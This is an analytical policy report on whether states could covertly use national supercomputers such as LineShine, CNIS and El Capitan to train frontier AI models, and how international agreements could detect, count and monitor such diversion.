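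In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. But Anthropic said only "most", and Vladimir Nesov replied that its strongest models, such as the Claude Fable series, may well have used more. He reasoned that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, the training methods of 2026 would reduce the operations needed for a similar model to about 10^26. This is one outsider's guess, but if it is right, such a model would need no more than nine months of CNIS's computing time.

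The right measure depends on the agreement. If companies could keep openly training larger models, a hidden program with 0.2% of the world's chips would fall further behind every year. If an agreement capped everyone at 10^25 operations per run, a covert run of 3 × 10^25 operations on CNIS would be three times the size of the largest run the other parties could lawfully start.

### What a program needs beyond the final run

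A final training run uses only part of a developer's computing. At 25% of peak, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in a year, enough for 130 runs of 10^26 operations each. Even if nine tenths of that went to serving users, the rest would cover 13 such runs. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

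A covert program would need extra compute, including for experiments to choose the model's design and settings. It would also have to allow for failed runs, like the two that Huginn's developers abandoned on Frontier.

Generating training data with an existing model takes little compute compared with a large training run. Each token needs only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training. Two trillion tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take 4 × 10^23 operations. If generation ran at only a tenth of the share of peak that training reaches, it would use as much machine time as 4 × 10^24 training operations, or 4% of a run of 10^26. Reinforcement learning can take much more compute, because the model writes many answers to each problem and learns only from comparing them.

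The table splits a year of China's three machines, about 2 × 10^26 operations at the middle shares, in two invented ways.

| Use | Copying a published recipe | Developing new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, with reinforcement learning | 50% | 20% |
| Failed and repeated runs | 20% | 15% |
| Experiments | 15% | 50% |
| Generating data | 15% | 15% |
| Operations in the final run | 1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |

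The copying program is just about possible in a year if it uses all three machines full-time. Its final run would occupy CNIS for nine months, and the rest of the work would use the other two machines and the remaining three months on CNIS. With a fifth of each machine, the program would take five years.

How close a state could get to the copying column depends on what others publish. According to backslashN, Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use it. Unmonitored supercomputers undermine that assumption, because the states that own them could use the published methods without running the experiments that produced them.

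### Which assumptions matter most

A 90-day run on all of CNIS at 20% of peak gives 3.3 × 10^25 operations. The next table changes one assumption of this estimate at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Operations in the final run | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25% fewer to 25% more | 2.5 to 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| Share of peak | 15% to 30% | 2.5 to 4.9 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Part of the computing left for the final run | 20% to 100% | 0.7 to 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 |
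| Length of the program | 30 days to a year | 1.1 to 13 × 10^25 | 12 |
| Share of the machine obtained | 5% to 100% | 0.2 to 3.3 × 10^25 | 20 |

Uncertainty about the hardware affects the totals least. Published node counts seem to be accurate to within about 25%, and much closer for well-documented machines. For example, Dongarra lists El Capitan at 11,520 nodes, only 2% more than its core count implies. Most of the technical work on these machines has gone into the share of peak performance they reach, but that share changes the totals by only a factor of two.

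The two widest ranges are for the share of a machine used and the number of days it is used, and both are political decisions. Using 20% of a machine for 450 days supplies as many operations as using the whole machine for 90, so a government worried about complaints from its scientists would probably prefer the longer, less noticeable run.

But a slow run falls behind as methods improve, because its designers fix most of their methods at the start. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A government could wait 360 days and then seize the whole machine for 90. It would finish on the same day as a 450-day run on a fifth of the machine and use the same number of operations, but newer methods would make those operations about three times as effective. Outsiders would also have less time to notice the run.

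### Better algorithms

A threefold annual gain is at the cautious end of the estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. The table shows how many days each machine would need to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2026, if the gains continue at either rate.

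| Machine | 2026 | 2028, at 3× a year | 2028, at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIS | 270 | 30 | 3 |
| LineShine | 880 | 98 | 9 |
| A fifth of LineShine | 4,400 | 490 | 44 |
| Fugaku | 3,700 | 410 | 37 |

Two years of progress would cut the time a machine needs to train such a model by a factor of nine at the lower rate and a hundred at the higher rate, a larger effect than that of any assumption in the previous table. Fugaku, which needs ten years in 2026, would need just over one in 2028 at the lower rate. Disagreement about the rate therefore changes estimates of a machine's value in 2028 more than disagreement about its speed.

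The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a higher estimate for the yearly drop in the cost of reproducing what an earlier model could do. A commenter agreed that 3× was too low for this measure but thought that even a yearly drop of 16 to 26 times was too high, partly because developers tune later models to the tests and test questions leak into the training data.

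A covert program might get less than the full gain. Some improvements come from data that companies keep private. Others, such as 4-bit training, depend on hardware that older supercomputers lack. An agreement that slowed AI research everywhere would also slow the gains, although a state could still use research published before the agreement took effect. McCandlish, however, expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

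These gains make operation counts a weaker guide to capability, and some developers want to pace themselves by other measures. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A more basic problem in judging a hidden program is that outsiders can't measure the loss of a model they have never seen. They can still estimate operations from the hardware, but each year they would have to lower their threshold for concern.

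Solstice, the 100,000-GPU system planned for Argonne, would more than triple the American peak and could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks at 25% of peak. Japan's planned FugakuNEXT would need about a month to do the same and would raise the country's total more than twentyfold.

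## Detecting a diverted machine and counting supercomputers in an agreement

A state that trained AI on a supercomputer it already owned would not need a new building, a shipment of chips or a new power line, which intelligence agencies usually look for. Other states would have to notice a change in how people used the machine. Most of the outward signs are weak, and the best evidence would probably come from the machine's users and its job records.

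### Papers, users and staff

Dongarra counted 14 Gordon Bell entries that used LineShine, six of which became finalists. Researchers published two more LineShine papers in September 2026: *CerebroSim*, which simulates the brain, and *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), which simulates the electrons in materials. Outsiders would notice if such papers stopped appearing, but only after a delay. Dongarra described the brain simulation in June, three months before the paper came out, so a 90-day takeover could end before any gap appeared.

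Papers also account for very little of the machine's time. The drug-screening run on Dongarra's list took 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes. If each of the 14 entries had used the whole machine for a full day, they would have filled 4% of a year. A government could let scientists keep publishing and still have most of the year free for training.

Users would notice sooner, but they would also have to tell someone outside. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors meet staff in person, in a building the inspectors secure themselves, because a state might be watching its employees' phones and computers. The state would have to send staff there regularly so that no single visit looked suspicious. Inspectors could then ask each person to check the state's official declarations.

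Whistleblowing could work well at a supercomputer centre. If a centre hid a training run by logging it as 5 million node-hours of fusion research, the members of the fusion group would know that they had never received those hours, and all of them would have to lie. A centre could get around this by inventing a project and staffing it with a few loyal people. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for tips, as American securities regulators do. In one case, three whistleblowers at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

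Movements of software staff are harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, and rates tracking them as feasible within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check on researchers, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. But a project that copied a published training recipe might need only a few dozen people, some of whom already work at the centre. Four engineers wrote Aurora's training library, and LineShine's programmers have already openly tuned its kernels.

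### Power

LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during its HPL run, according to TOP500. Training would probably draw about as much, because it also keeps the matrix units busy. Someone monitoring the machine's power use would therefore have trouble telling training from the heavy scientific computing it is meant to do.

Wasil and colleagues think that an accurate energy reading should give a reasonable estimate of the operations a site has performed. The calculation is simple:

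**operations = energy used × operations per joule**

The second factor depends on the workload. At 42.2 megawatts, LineShine uses about one gigawatt-hour a day. The table shows how much computation it could do with that energy at four of its published speeds, assuming the same power draw at each.

| Work | Speed (exaFLOPS) | Billion operations per joule | Operations in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP (mixed precision) | 7.92 | 188 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
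| HPL (FP64) | 2.20 | 52 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Training the Earth-observation model (BF16) | 1.54 | 36 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| HPCG (FP64, limited by memory) | 0.022 | 0.5 | 1.9 × 10^21 |

The top figure is 360 times the bottom one. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because a chip uses less power while it waits for memory. Baker and colleagues expect that modelling could reduce the error for any given workload, but an inspector who already knew the workload would have little need for the meter.

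Power meters can still set an upper limit on how much training a machine could have done. If LineShine used only 10 gigawatt-hours in a quarter, it could not have done more than about 1.3 × 10^24 training operations at its best published efficiency. The pattern of power use might also help, because a long training run draws steady power for weeks, with small dips when it saves a checkpoint or a node fails. But a busy science centre also runs day and night, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could tolerate training 20% more slowly to disguise the pattern.

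### Network traffic and job records

A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose putting taps between AI chips and comparing the traffic with the owner's declared work. Training has a distinctive traffic pattern, with a similar amount of data crossing the machine every few seconds for weeks. Many simulations mainly exchange data between neighbouring regions, though LineShine's turbulence program keeps rearranging its whole grid across the nodes. A permitted weather model also has much the same traffic pattern as a language model, so inspectors would have to look at the contents of the data to tell them apart.

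LineShine's network would be awkward to tap. The network hardware sits inside the processor package, so inspectors would have to put the taps on the cables, and Dongarra counts about 200,000 network ports. At full speed the nodes would send 4.5 petabytes per second, which is too much to store, so inspectors would have to work from samples.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours a physical limit, with fast links only inside small pods of, for example, 128 chips. On LineShine, such a pod would be 64 nodes. Suppose each pod trains its own copy of the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier two-site example and has a 25-gigabit link to the outside. Sending the gradients would take 64 seconds per step, while the arithmetic takes the whole machine about 7 seconds. Synchronous training would therefore be roughly ten times slower. The limit would also cripple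 climate and turbulence simulations that span thousands of nodes, which are the reason to build such a machine.

The scheduler's job records are more promising. Inspectors could use them for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, which means adding up the verified jobs and asking what filled the remaining time. LineShine provides 49 million node-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10^24 operations, at 12% of peak, would take about 4.8 million of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than nine tenths of the machine's time to rule out such a run.

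A state could forge the log, so inspectors would also need to rerun samples of the declared work. They could restart a job from a checkpoint and see whether it produced the declared result. That would be easy for drug screening, where they could recheck a few compounds on a few nodes. A turbulence run that needs most of the machine would be much harder to repeat, and small rounding differences would keep the results from matching exactly.

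### What the verification proposals cover

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose agreement each method requires. The last column of the table applies each one to a supercomputer whose existence is already known.

| Method | Whose agreement it needs | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | nobody's | almost nothing, since the building and cooling are already there |
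| Whistleblowers | nobody's | changes in use, if someone talks |
| Energy monitoring | nobody's | a ceiling on the work done |
| Customs data | nobody's | nothing, unless the owner imports more chips |
| Financial intelligence | nobody's | little, since the state need not buy anything large |
| Data centre inspections | the suspected state's | which jobs ran, if inspectors can check the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | the suspected state's | nothing about a machine already built |
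| AI developer inspections | the suspected state's | the program, if its staff work for a known developer |
| Chip location tracking | chip makers' | that the chips are still in place |
| Chips that report their own use | chip makers' | forbidden training, on chips with this feature |

Methods that need nobody's agreement are mainly useful for finding hidden sites. Apart from whistleblowing, nearly all the methods that could expose a diversion need cooperation. For LineShine, even the last two would need China's consent, because the processor is a Chinese design.

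Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could start fairly soon, while the first three need research and testing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the treaty proposals it reviews depend on chip metering and proofs of training that do not yet exist at the required quality.

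These proposals mostly focus on commercial AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight of them and explicitly exclude CPUs. They are fairly optimistic about known sites, because inspectors could always shut one down as a last resort. Shutting down a machine that forecasts the weather would be a harsher remedy than shutting down one that only trains AI.

An earlier draft treaty does name supercomputers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires states to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. Koopmanschap and Barten collect the training limits in this draft and three others, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table shows how long two machines would need to reach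 each limit, at the middle shares of peak performance used above.

| Draft | Largest training run allowed | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 9 days | 1.3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3 months | 13 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 24 years | 3.6 years |

How an agreement should treat supercomputers therefore depends heavily on its limit.

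### Exempting science

An agreement could leave scientific machines out. They hold about 1% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors have limited time. An exemption would also keep foreign inspectors out of weapons laboratories, which might make the agreement easier to sign.

Strict monitoring of supercomputers might also just move the cheating to hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and LineShine is equal to about 11,000. A state that could hide a cluster of that size would have little reason to risk diverting a famous supercomputer.

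But a hidden cluster needs uncounted chips. If the agreement tracked chips well, uncounted chips would become scarce, and exempt supercomputers would be the obvious substitute. An exemption for "science" would also be impossible to check without monitoring the work, and a monitored machine would not really be exempt.

An exemption by size would be more defensible. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, no machine now running could reach the limit within a year, so exempting them all would carry little risk at first. That would not last long, because Solstice, the system planned for Argonne, could reach 10^27 in about seven months. Under a limit of 10^25, even Fugaku would be near the limit.

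### Declaring and monitoring

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register their covered clusters and require them to update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would be on site and could use cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. This is less intrusive for an open centre than it sounds, since places like Frontier already publish their projects and log every job. Monitoring would also let the science continue, which is the main reason to prefer it to a ban.

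The agreement could still do a lot of harm to science. Under the draft, on-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve any training run above 10^22 operations. The weather model AERIS, at its fastest speed on Aurora, would pass that threshold in 16 minutes. Scher and colleagues encourage climate, drug and materials research, and they allow exceptions for work that the agreement's technical body considers safe. But if inspectors could not tell what a machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

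Pre-approving programs would reduce the disruption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which inspectors read a program's code once, record its power pattern, and later check only that the pattern still matches. This would work well for a forecasting centre that runs the same model every day, but much less well for Frontier, where hundreds of projects keep changing their code.

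Classified machines are the hardest to monitor. El Capitan's job records could reveal which weapons simulations Livermore runs, when, and at what scale. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though they admit that other parties might find this unfair. They also point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving a former missile plant without entering the plant. That precedent does not carry over well, because a missile has to leave through the gate, while a trained model with 100 billion parameters fits on a small disk and may never need to leave.

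Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly secured computer that would examine the secret data and release only a short verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". Nobody has shown that such a system would satisfy a weapons laboratory.

### Counting by low-precision speed

An agreement could instead count every machine by its 16-bit speed, whatever its chips or purpose. LineShine shows why the chip type should not matter, because Sun Yat-sen University (SYSU), which led the project, advertises that LineShine's CPUs run AI tasks without GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adopts the American export-control definition of an AI chip and concludes that most CPUs can be left out. That is reasonable for ordinary server processors, which train slowly, but not for CPUs like LineShine's.

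If an agreement counted only AI accelerators, China would have to declare CNIS but could leave out LineShine. The rule might make machines like LineShine more attractive. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of AI data centres could move their non-AI work to CPUs to simplify verification, which assumes that CPUs are harmless.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by counting FP16 speed or accelerator memory. Its limit equals 33 LineShine nodes by speed, or 21 by memory if the LX2's fast memory counts as accelerator memory. The whole machine is nearly 700 times the limit.

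The choice of measure still matters a great deal, as a comparison of LineShine with El Capitan shows.

| Measure | LineShine (exaFLOPS) | El Capitan (exaFLOPS) | LineShine as a percentage of El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL score | 2.20 | 1.81 | 122% |
| HPL-MxP score | 7.92 | 16.7 | 47% |
| 16-bit peak | 10.9 | 44.1 | 25% |
| Estimated training speed | 1.3 | 8.8 | 15% |

HPL-MxP would rank the machines correctly where HPL would not, but an owner who wanted a low count could run the benchmark badly or not at all. The 16-bit peak is harder to manipulate because inspectors can calculate it from the chips. It overstates LineShine's performance, but correcting for this in an agreement would lead to repeated disputes about software.

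The same rule would also count a climate computer as if it only trained AI. If the agreement capped each country's total, the United States would have to give up about 45,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere to keep El Capitan. Scientists could fairly object that the rule penalized them for a risk they had not created. It might still be the least bad option for classified machines, because the other parties would need to know only the number and type of chips, which El Capitan's owners have already published.

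Counting supercomputers cannot show whether one has switched to AI training. A state could report LineShine's 10.9 exaFLOPS accurately and still use the machine for a forbidden run. Counting works best as a first step, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where the count determines which machines inspectors must monitor. Counting and monitoring work well together at open centres. If a weapons laboratory refused monitoring, the other parties would have to assume that its machine could be training AI all year, and set their limits accordingly.
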